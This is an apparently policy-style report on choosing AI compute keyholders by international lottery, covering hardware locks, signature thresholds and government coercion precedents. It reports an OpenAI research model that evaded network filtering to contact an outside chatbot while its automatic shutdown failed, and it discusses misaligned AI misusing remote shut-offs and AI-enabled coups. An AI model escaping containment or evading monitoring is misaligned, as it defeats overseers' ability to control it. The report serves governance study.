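# Choosing AI compute keyholders by a lottery across many countries

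## What would an AI compute keyholder do, and what is a lottery for the post?

AI compute is the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. AI policy researchers have proposed locking this hardware so that the largest jobs start only after several independent parties approve them with cryptographic signatures, an arrangement they call multiparty control. A keyholder is a person or body whose signature counts towards that approval. Nobody has built the lock or holds such a post today.

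Most proposals would give the keys to governments, regulators or auditors. The keys could instead go to ordinary citizens chosen by lottery, much as courts choose jurors. If those citizens all lived in one country, its government would have legal and physical power over them all. Drawing them from many countries might remove that weakness, but it would create other difficulties. No global lottery has yet given anyone binding power over AI compute, so the evidence has to come from related cases, such as citizens' assemblies and international bodies that have faced pressure from governments.

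### From a proposal to a running job

Suppose a company wants to train a new model on fifty thousand chips. Under multiparty control, it would first send the keyholders a description of how much computation the job needs, what the model is for and what precautions surround it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives an idea of what such a description could include. In it, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and the investigation of cases where a model misbehaved.

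The keyholders then review the file. They need enough detail to judge the run, but some of that detail may be a trade secret or concern private individuals. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and suggested carefully limiting what keyholders see. They also raised the possibility of using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it. A company might use one to prove that a run stays under a certain size without revealing the model's design.

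Keyholders who approve a job then sign it digitally. A digital signature uses two matching numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the hardware stores. The hardware uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from the right person and that nobody has altered the signed file since. Each approval therefore covers only one job, and a company could not collect signatures for a modest run and reuse them for a larger one, provided the hardware can measure what it is running.

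That measurement is the hard part. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and everything else, inside the same sealed enclosure, with access to all the instructions and data going in and out. The processor would block any job that lacked the necessary signatures. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a response that erases the secret keys inside and could also blow microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the chip.

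Even a perfect guarantee processor could detect only the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same on the chip whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. So keyholders could rely on the hardware for a job's size and type, but would have to judge its purpose from the file and whatever else they knew about the company.

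### Whose signatures would count

Sastry and colleagues described dividing control of a metaphorical "start switch" through digital votes and vetoes. They named government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as possible holders. Their precedent was the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that opens only when more than one authorised person takes part. They called the idea speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. They also raised the main objection, which is that multiparty control makes it harder for one reckless actor to go ahead alone but gives great power to everyone with a veto, and people with vetoes have blocked many useful things before.

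*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) includes the lock in a proposed treaty on advanced chips, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chips for a large training run would start working only once all parties had approved the job, which Belfield describes as "akin to distributing a veto". Belfield stresses that this would make smuggled chips of little use to anyone who could not get the approvals.

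The flexHEG design leaves the choice of keyholders open. According to Petrie and colleagues, the power to set a chip's rules could go to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A job might need a licence from any one government on a list, from a majority of them or from all. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, weigh these options for states voting on rule changes. Requiring unanimity keeps any one group from using the rules for its own political ends, but a new restriction then has to wait until the government least worried about the risk agrees. Under majority voting, several states could combine against another, for instance by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that state. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to bargain for a veto.

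The keyholders named in the hardware proposals are institutions, although other people have proposed citizens' assemblies to deliberate about AI. The hardware proposals leave largely open who should hold the keys, and a lottery would be a different way to choose keyholders.

### The state of the hardware

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the most recent engineering survey of the field, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms in April 2026 on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" down to "speculative". Ansari rated multiparty control of training runs "speculative", found no prototype, and listed several open questions: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory fails to respond, how much delay the approvals would add and how to choose the signatories.

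Some components are closer to ready than the full system. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already carries secret keys fused in at the factory and can prove to an outsider which firmware it is running. Companies sell this as a way to protect customers' data in the cloud. Ansari thinks it could be adapted in the near term to check licences against an ordinary commercial cheat. Resisting a government that has the chips in its own buildings would need research that nobody has finished. At the time of the survey, the protection also did not yet extend across many chips working together, and a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of them.

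Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. On those figures, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, older, unlocked chips would keep working.

Since complete protection against a determined state may be out of reach, Ansari would settle for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, like the seals international inspectors use on nuclear material. If that is the best engineers can do, a state with the chips on its territory could still override the keyholders' refusal, but it would have trouble doing so in secret.

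### Who decides today

AI companies currently decide whether to start, pause or resume their own frontier training runs, within whatever limits governments impose. For example, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September 2026, an internal OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

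OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had already slowed its training in August after an earlier escape (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). To end the autumn pause, OpenAI had to validate its own fixes and complete further testing. Work had resumed by late October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards on site. A keyholder would have more power than these assessors, because the chips would not run without the keyholder's signature.

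OpenAI also built a better off-switch. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring software that finds a serious problem in a model's activity sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time that job requests model output, the system checks its permission and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, every request fails until the service is back.

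This is close in spirit to a keyholder lock, and it works. It is also software, on one company's machines, under that company's control.

Governments can tax, inspect, fine or close a data centre on their soil, and some can decide who gets chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Belfield points out that the few companies that dominate the supply of such chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. There are also few buyers. Writing in 2024, Belfield thought international rules could concentrate on five to ten very large firms: Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, the AI developers in partnership with them, and their Chinese equivalents. A lock on frontier compute would therefore bind a few companies and need the consent, or at least the tolerance, of a few states.

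Governments mostly lack a way to check how much computing AI developers use. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, but Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures the companies supply themselves.

### Fifteen keyholders drawn by lot

Sortition means choosing office-holders or panel members by lottery. Organisers usually combine the lottery with quotas, which reserve set numbers of seats so that the group resembles the population in traits such as sex, age, education or region. Small panels need quotas because a purely random draw can easily produce an unbalanced group. If fifteen people were drawn without quotas from a population that is half male and half female, one sex would get four seats or fewer in roughly one draw in eight. Quotas prevent such imbalances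 in the traits the organisers list, but other traits are left to chance.

The argument for choosing keyholders by lottery is that nobody appoints them. A minister who names the members of a commission can choose loyal ones, and a company that picks its own overseers has an interest in choosing lenient ones. If the lottery is honest, neither can know in advance who will hold the keys. The weakness is that the draw selects people without technical training or an institution to support them, and once their names are known, they are as exposed to pressure as anyone else.

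A simple example will serve from here on. Fifteen citizens each hold one key, and a job needs ten signatures. Ten is the threshold, and the usual way to write it is *k* of *n*, here 10 of 15. A blocking minority is the smallest number of keyholders who can prevent authorisation by refusing to sign, and it equals *n* − *k* + 1. With fifteen keyholders and a threshold of ten, that makes six. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few: if five people refuse, ten remain, and ten can sign.)

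Raising the threshold makes a job harder to authorise and easier to block:

| Signatures needed, out of 15 | Refusals that block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 1 |

The bottom row is the unanimity that Belfield describes, which may suit a few governments with permanent staff but would work badly for fifteen private citizens. If each citizen were unreachable one time in ten, through illness, travel or a dead telephone, and these absences were unrelated, all fifteen would be available for only about one request in five. With a threshold of ten, absences alone would block roughly one request in 440, or about one in sixteen if each person were unreachable one time in five. Even a 10-of-15 threshold therefore needs keyholders who answer reasonably promptly.

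With a threshold of ten, the panel also cannot approve two contradictory plans unless at least five people sign both, because any two groups of ten drawn from the same fifteen people share at least five members.

### Starting and stopping

The risks depend heavily on whether the keys start a job or stop one. If they start it, the chips do nothing until ten keyholders act, so anyone who wants an unsafe run to go ahead has to win over, deceive or coerce ten of them. Blocking a run takes only six, which makes obstruction the likelier problem. A rival company or hostile state that controls six keyholders can delay a competitor's work for months or demand payment to let it proceed.

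A stop key halts a job already under way, so the job keeps running if the keyholders do nothing. If a stop order needs ten signatures, six people who refuse can keep a dangerous model running. If it needs only one, a single bribed, frightened or mistaken person can shut down a service that hospitals or banks depend on. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers, or a misaligned AI system, could use a remote shut-off to attack the computing infrastructure it was meant to make safer.

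Engineering limits how keyholders could stop a job. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block a command to stop. They consider a licence that expires the only reliable remote off-switch. Keyholders would therefore stop a job by declining to renew its licence, and six refusals would be enough, just as they are to prevent a job from starting. Stopping would also be slow. If licences last a week and evidence of danger turns up on the second day, the job may run for five more days. Hourly licences would shorten the delay but require ten people to sign twenty-four times a day.

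Control Room avoids the problem because a machine answers each request for permission. In the notation above it is a 1-of-1 lock, and OpenAI both holds the key and operates the machines behind it. The September incident unfolded over minutes and hours, and fifteen citizens in different time zones could hardly have read a file and voted that quickly. Emergency stops will probably have to stay with the operator's own staff and software. A panel could more realistically decide whether a job may begin, continue past a review date or resume after an emergency halt. OpenAI made the last of these decisions itself in October.

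Because licences must be renewed, six keyholders could also threaten to let them all lapse and demand concessions from everyone who uses the chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss the same threat among states. One remedy is to let a smaller group extend the permission already in force, but a few signers could then secretly prolong the old, looser rules after the full group had agreed on stricter ones. Another is what Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset, under which a chip without a current licence could still run small jobs and jobs that authorities had permanently approved. If the panel of fifteen deadlocked, new training runs would then stop, but most existing services would continue. Aarne and Petrie consider such a ruleset technically very difficult for early versions of the hardware. Permanent approval is also risky, because a model's dangers may be discovered only long after its release.

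All these numbers assume that the keyholders decide independently. Aarne and Petrie note in a footnote that a state with several votes could divide them among independent representatives, and would then have a reason to force those representatives to vote together. The same applies to fifteen citizens of one country. A government that can pressure the ten keyholders needed to produce a signature, or the six needed to block one, can very likely pressure all fifteen. This report calls that danger shared-jurisdiction capture.

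## Why would a panel drawn from one country be exposed to its government?

A bribe to one keyholder leaves the other fourteen honest, but a government can send the same order to all fifteen on the same morning. The argument that shared-jurisdiction capture makes a national panel unsafe has four steps:

1. Multiparty control protects against misuse only as far as the keyholders fail independently of one another.
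2. The members of a national panel all live under one government, which can order, arrest or search any of them.
3. Once that government has the power and the will to reach one member, reaching the others costs it little more.
4. That government, or the person who leads it, may be among those the lock ought to restrain.

If all four hold, a national panel protects well against a reckless company or a criminal gang and poorly against its own government.

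A government may itself be a danger, although most proposals for multiparty control would give governments a key. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists heads of state alongside the leaders of AI projects and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power, and argues that they could do so even in an established democracy. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders, but AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. The scenario depends on AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and a leader would presumably need frontier compute to build it. If the lock on that compute works, the leader would need signatures from ten keyholders.

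Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power. It has more confidence in safeguards that nobody can remove alone, such as technically enforced terms of service. A keyholder lock looks like a good example, but only while no single person can command ten keyholders.

### What one shared cause does to the odds

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that disables several supposedly separate safeguards. Let *s* be the chance that a government gains control of the whole panel, and let *Q* be the chance that enough keyholders fail independently to reach the threshold. The chance of an improper approval is then

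*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *Q*

Suppose each keyholder on the 10-of-15 panel has a 10% chance of failing, which here means signing because of a bribe, a threat or a trick. There are 3,003 ways to choose ten people out of fifteen, and for each group the chance that exactly those ten fail is 0.1<sup>10</sup> × 0.9<sup>5</sup>. Summing these chances and adding the rarer cases in which eleven or more fail gives a *Q* of about 2 in 10 million. If there is also a 2% chance that the government reaches everyone, *P* rises to about 2%, roughly a hundred thousand times *Q*.

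| Panel of 15, each failing 10% of the time | Independent failures only | With a 2% chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten improper signatures | about 2 in 10 million | about 2.0% |
| At least six improper refusals | about 1 in 440 | about 2.2% |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often keyholders would give in or how often a government would try to make them. If each keyholder failed 30% of the time instead of 10%, the chance of an improper approval would still be only 2.4%. Adding keys would hardly help, since thirty keyholders with a threshold of twenty would cut the independent risk to about one in nine trillion but leave the total at 2%. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of capture would be more than 500 times the independent risk for the panel of fifteen.

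The formula treats capture as all or nothing, but real people would vary. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance the government tries to coerce the panel, and that each keyholder under pressure gives in half the time, independently of the others. At least ten would then sign in about 15% of attempts, which lowers the overall risk of a forced approval to 0.3%. Blocking a job would be much easier, because at least six would give in and refuse to sign in about 85% of attempts. The keyholders' courage is therefore decent protection against forced approvals but weak protection against a government that wants to stop a rival's job. Even the protection against forced approvals assumes that the government needs the keyholders' cooperation. Police who seized the signing devices and the codes that unlock them could sign for themselves.

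### Orders that governments have given

The closest evidence of how a government might treat keyholders comes from cases in which governments compelled technology companies.

Britain's dispute with Apple is a useful parallel because it concerned who held cryptographic keys. Martin (2026) explains in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple's Advanced Data Protection creates and stores encryption keys on customers' own devices. Apple never holds the keys, so it cannot read those customers' cloud accounts even when it receives a lawful request. The British government ordered Apple to keep the ability to access account contents, using a "technical capability notice" under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users, apparently to comply.

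The government went to the one company that supplied the system, so it did not have to collect keys from millions of people. Whoever ran a national panel's signing software would be a similar weak point, even if all fifteen members were honest.

The notice was also secret. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges who heard the case at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, write that when Apple challenged the government in early 2025, the government argued that the claim's existence must stay secret and that any hearing should not appear in the daily case list. The tribunal disagreed, and that April it revealed the parties and the subject of the case. The government still would not confirm or deny the notice. According to a letter from two members of the US Congress, which the judges quote, Apple had to ask Britain's permission to discuss the matter with US officials. Britain let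 it brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but prohibited it from discussing the issue in further detail with Congress. When the tribunal sat again in September 2026, it excluded Apple from part of the hearing, and a lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal argued in Apple's interest.

A secrecy rule like this would do particular harm to a panel, because each keyholder would receive the order alone and could not lawfully ask the others whether they had received one. The hardware would accept their signatures, because a signature made under duress passes the same mathematical check as any other. Section 253 covers operators of communications services, so it would probably not apply to a private citizen who held a key, but Parliament could pass a law that did.

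Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. A keyholder in China who received a request under that article would be legally obliged to help and to say nothing about it.

The American cases happened largely in public. In 2026 the US government had a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that the department had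 other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Congress passed that law in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War (Bloomberg, *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat*, 2026).

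In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on behalf of Anthropic, which he runs. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth went ahead with the supply chain label. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

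Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto, and a blocking minority of keyholders would have one. Anthropic's was weaker, because its restrictions were contract terms that it could not enforce technically, and it could not directly see how the department used Claude. A hardware lock would be much harder to ignore, so a government that badly wanted an approval would have more reason to pressure the people who could give it. Those people would also have fewer means of resisting. Anthropic had lawyers and a public platform when it received three days' notice, while fifteen citizens might have neither unless the panel's founders had provided them.

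In June the government used a different power, and Anthropic complied within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that a directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, which Anthropic understood to involve a way around Fable's safeguards. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all its customers late that day (Kahn, 2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

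The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

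A keyholder panel might also halt a model over a safety concern, and Anthropic said in the same statement that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. The episode is relevant because, on a Friday evening, a private letter without detailed reasons was enough to switch off a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An order based on nationality could also stop a panel's foreign members from reading a company's file.

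### Would courts, the press and elections protect the panel?

A defender of national panels can cite the same cases. The Washington Post broke the story of the British notice, and campaign groups then brought their own claim against the government. In November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the notice existed, rejecting the argument that even confirming it would damage national security. In the United States, Senators Warren and Kim objected in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act for such a purpose. According to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the supply chain label and the ban on federal use on 26 March. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and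 denied it due process.

Institutions like these surely lower the chance of capture. If they cut it from 2% to 0.2%, someone who worried mainly about careless companies might consider that good enough.

Others may deny that a government overruling its own citizens' panel counts as capture. After the November ruling, a British government spokesperson told Martin that decisions about public safety belong to elected governments and independent judges, not to the boardrooms of technology companies. One could say the same of a panel of fifteen unelected people. That is a good argument in ordinary disagreements between a government and a panel, but it does not cover a leader who wants the signatures in order to escape the next election, which is the kind of danger Forethought has in mind.

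Courts also take much longer to rule than a keyholder takes to sign an approval. Judge Lin's first order came about four weeks after the ban, and her full ruling took six months. The British tribunal confirmed the notice more than a year and a half after Apple first sued, and it will not hear arguments on whether the notice was lawful until the first half of 2027. The June directive lasted eighteen days and ended when the minister who issued it changed his mind. A company could make a lot of progress on a training run in any of these periods. A judge could cancel the approval afterwards, but by then someone might have copied the model.

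Judges are more cautious in wartime. Anthropic had also challenged the supply chain label under a separate statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the label. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing the supply of military AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court upheld the label by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of danger the statute requires for blacklisting.

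Two federal courts have reached opposite results on parallel labels for the same company. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Morse may be right, but a keyholder would have to decide whether to defy an order before anyone knew.

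These weaknesses tend to occur together, when the lock matters most. A government is most likely to want control of frontier AI in a war or when its leader is trying to stay in power, which is also when secrecy is easiest to justify and judges are most reluctant to intervene. Forethought imagines a popular president who installs AI systems loyal to the presidency across the executive branch. The press protests and officials resign, but the judiciary, under pressure, lets it proceed. An average 2% chance of capture per year could therefore mean near certainty in one year out of fifty and almost no risk in the others.

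A national panel could make every approval wait before it takes effect, to give a court time to step in. Judging by Judge Lin's first order, a month might be enough. The delay would hold up every job honest companies submit, and it would not help against a secret order that nobody challenged or a leader who ignored the courts.

In the Apple case, one of the more effective checks came from abroad. In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down" because the American vice-president was annoyed. The following month Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The relief may have been brief, since the Financial Times later reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Carmichael and colleagues recount these events in their judgment. The US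 government had leverage because Apple is an American company with American customers, and the British government could not silence American officials. Choosing keyholders from several countries would give other governments a similar stake in the panel, although each keyholder's home government could still pressure them.

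## Could each keyholder's own government still control that person?

If the fifteen keyholders come from fifteen countries, no single government can give orders to the whole panel. But each can still give orders to its own citizen, whose home its police can search and whom its courts can summon. A treaty could forbid this. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has twice advised that someone working for the UN was protected against their own government, but the protection came late both times.

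### A Romanian expert under house arrest

In March 1984 the UN Commission on Human Rights elected Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian nominated by his own country, to a sub-commission of independent experts. The following year the sub-commission asked him to write a report on human rights and young people. Mazilu recalls in *First person* that he included abuses in Romania, and that the government then told the UN he had fallen seriously ill with a heart attack in May 1987, when in fact it had detained him.

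The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention on the Privileges* (1989) describes what the UN knew about Mazilu's situation. In letters that reached UN staff, he wrote that the Romanian authorities had forced him out of his government posts and refused him a travel permit. In February 1988 a foreign ministry commission asked him to give up the report "voluntarily". He refused, and complained of strong pressure on himself and his family. That August the UN sent telegrams inviting him to Geneva, but they never arrived, and the UN office in Bucharest could not find him. A Romanian diplomat called the case an internal matter between a citizen and his government.

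Romania had meanwhile nominated a new member, Ion Diaconu, who offered to write the report instead. UN officials replied that only the sub-commission or a higher body could change the author. A government might likewise declare an inconvenient keyholder unfit and offer another citizen, so the panel would need the final say on who is fit to serve.

Mazilu got his text out in instalments, and the UN published it in July 1989. By then the UN's Economic and Social Council had asked the court for an opinion. The vote was 24 to 8 with 19 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states voting or abstaining supported the request.

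The question concerned a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities. Its Section 22 protects "experts on missions" from arrest, and from legal process over what they say and do in the job. It also makes their papers inviolable and lets them communicate in code, both of which would suit a keyholder. Romania argued that an occasional rapporteur was not such an expert, and that an expert's protection began only when the expert left on a journey connected with the mission.

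On 15 December 1989 the court unanimously found that Section 22 applied to Mazilu. It reasoned that experts are covered even if they have no contract, draw no salary and do not travel, and that they can invoke the immunity against their state of nationality or residence. Government delegates cannot invoke immunity against their own state, because the convention expressly rules this out. A citizen chosen by lot to serve in a personal capacity would therefore have a stronger legal claim to immunity from their own government than a keyholder who represents one, provided the panel belonged to the UN or had a similar treaty. A private foundation would meet neither condition, so its keyholders would lack this claim.

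States can opt out of Section 22 for their own nationals and residents by entering a reservation when they join the convention, which leaves a large gap. The court named two states that had done so, Mexico and the United States. Section 22 might therefore give an American keyholder no protection from the US government, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading AI companies. Appointing keyholders as full UN officials would not solve this, since the court listed six states with reservations to the article on officials, again including the United States.

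The opinion was advisory, and Romania had opted out of the clause that could have made it decisive. A revolution overthrew the government the same month, so nobody can know whether it would have complied. Mazilu writes in the final version of the report, *Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Children* (1992), that the house arrest lasted until the revolution. He became vice-president in the new government and resigned in January 1990 over what he called its "Stalinist methods", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vice President Quits in Romania, Charges ‘Stalinist Methods’* (1990). By 1998 he was representing Romania at the UN's commission on trade law, which elected him chairman (United Nations' *Dumitru Mazilu, of Romania, Elected Chairman of UNCITRAL* (1998)).

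### Four lawsuits in Malaysia

In 1994 the Commission on Human Rights appointed Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian jurist, to investigate threats to the independence of judges and lawyers worldwide. Two Malaysian companies sued him for slander after a trade magazine published an interview with him in November 1995. The International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999) describes how the UN Secretary-General certified that he had spoken in his official role and was immune. Malaysia never detained him, but its foreign minister then filed a certificate with the trial court that left out this finding, and refused repeated UN requests to correct it.

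The trial judge treated the Secretary-General's note as a mere opinion, let the case go ahead and ordered Cumaraswamy to pay costs. By November 1997 he faced four suits. In February 1998 Malaysia's highest court refused to hear his appeal, describing him as "an unpaid, part-time provider of information". A court could describe a keyholder chosen by lottery in much the same way.

In April 1999 the International Court of Justice found, by fourteen votes to one, that Cumaraswamy was immune. It held, by thirteen to two, that the Malaysian government should have told its courts about the Secretary-General's finding. The judges agreed unanimously that he should not have to pay any costs those courts imposed. Malaysia, unlike Romania, had accepted that the opinion would be decisive.

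Even so, the suits continued for two more years. Malaysiakini's *Last of defamation suits against UN Special Rapporteur to be withdrawn* reports that a court registrar ruled the opinion not binding and refused to strike out one of the suits. In July 2000 a High Court judge, RK Nathan, reversed that decision but left Cumaraswamy to pay his own legal costs, contrary to the opinion. Nathan also questioned whether the UN should have asked a Malaysian to investigate Malaysia's judges, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan objected in writing to the prime minister. The remaining plaintiffs dropped their cases in 2001. The four claims totaled 280 million ringgit, worth more than US$100 million when the first suits were filed.

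The plaintiffs in that case were private parties, and the government contributed mainly by withholding a document. A keyholder who refuses to approve a training run could face a similar lawsuit if the company sues for its losses and the keyholder's government does nothing to stop it. Few people chosen by lottery could afford the lawyers, and some would approve the run to avoid being sued. The treaty that creates the panel could reduce this danger by requiring the panel to pay its members' legal costs from the first day, whatever the national courts decide.

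### The president of Interpol

Interpol, the police cooperation body based in Lyon, elected Meng Hongwei president in 2016, and he kept his post as China's vice-minister of public security. In late September 2018 he travelled from France to China and disappeared. China did not inform Interpol, which had to formally request news of its president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China sentences ex-boss of Interpol to 13 years for bribes* (2020).

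On 7 October, Interpol's *Media statement concerning the resignation of Mr Meng Hongwei* (2018) announced that Meng had resigned "with immediate effect" and that a vice-president would take over. Human Rights Watch's *Interpol’s Curious Unconcern About Its Disappeared Ex-Chief* (2018) points out that the Chinese authorities had passed on the resignation while still refusing to say where he was. A month later, Interpol's secretary general, Jürgen Stock, said there had been no reason to suspect that anything was forced or wrong, and that the rules forbade him to investigate Meng's fate.

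In January 2020 a court in Tianjin sentenced Meng to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking about $2.1 million in bribes. He had confessed and did not appeal. His wife Grace, who has asylum in France, calls the charges politically motivated (DW's *Ex-Interpol chief sentenced to 13 years in jail* (2020)). She brought a claim against Interpol at the Permanent Court of Arbitration for failing to protect him and his family. Interpol disputes her allegations and, according to Scroll.in, had said the disappearance was a matter only for France and China.

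The bribery charges may have been true. A keyholder who takes bribes ought to lose the key, and a treaty should not make prosecution impossible. The 1946 convention gives the UN Secretary-General the right and the duty to waive an expert's immunity when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Under a similar rule, a government would have to show its evidence to the panel's administrators before making an arrest. It could still ignore the rule, but it would be openly breaking a treaty, and the administrators would have to respond.

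Every way the panel could respond to a keyholder's detention has a drawback. If it keeps the detained keyholder in post, as the UN kept Mazilu, that person's silence counts as a refusal, so five more refusals are enough to block a job instead of six. If it accepts a resignation passed on by the government, as Interpol did, the government has removed someone it disliked. Drawing the replacement from the same country would let the government repeat the process until the lottery produced somebody obedient. Drawing from a different country would be safer, but it would let a government that wanted none of its citizens on the panel keep them off.

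### Loyalty without an order

Some keyholders might favour their country without any pressure. The best-studied evidence comes from the International Court of Justice, whose judges must be impartial but sometimes hear cases involving their own states. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) tested statistically whether judges' votes in cases since 1946 followed their national ties. Judges voted for their home states about 90% of the time. That share alone is weak evidence of bias, because a state may simply have the better case, so a fairer test compares these judges with those who have no such tie to either side. The study found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as rich as their own. The evidence was weaker for states with similar political systems, weaker still for similar cultures, and weak or absent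 for regional and military alignments.

Later work mostly confirms the preference for the home state. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, examined cases from 2005 to 2016 and again found strong evidence that judges favour their home or appointing states, along with states that share their language. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, is less reassuring about politics than the 2005 study. Dyevre placed judges on a scale based on how often they voted with one another up to January 2023. The judges divided along much the same lines as their home states do on a similar, existing scale based on UN General Assembly votes.

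Dyevre used only votes on which the judges disagreed, so the result describes how they split, not how often they did. They can also agree across political lines, as when American, Soviet, Chinese and Polish judges joined the unanimous opinion on Mazilu.

PoliSciData's *Cultural Bias?*, by contrast, summarises a study of dissents at the European Court of Human Rights that found no systematic cultural or geopolitical bias. The study did find that career insecurity may lead some judges to favour their own government when it is a party. *Impartiality US Influence In International Trade Courts*, a paper on judges at the World Trade Organization, reviews this mixed literature and considers it unclear whether states can exert influence through international judges.

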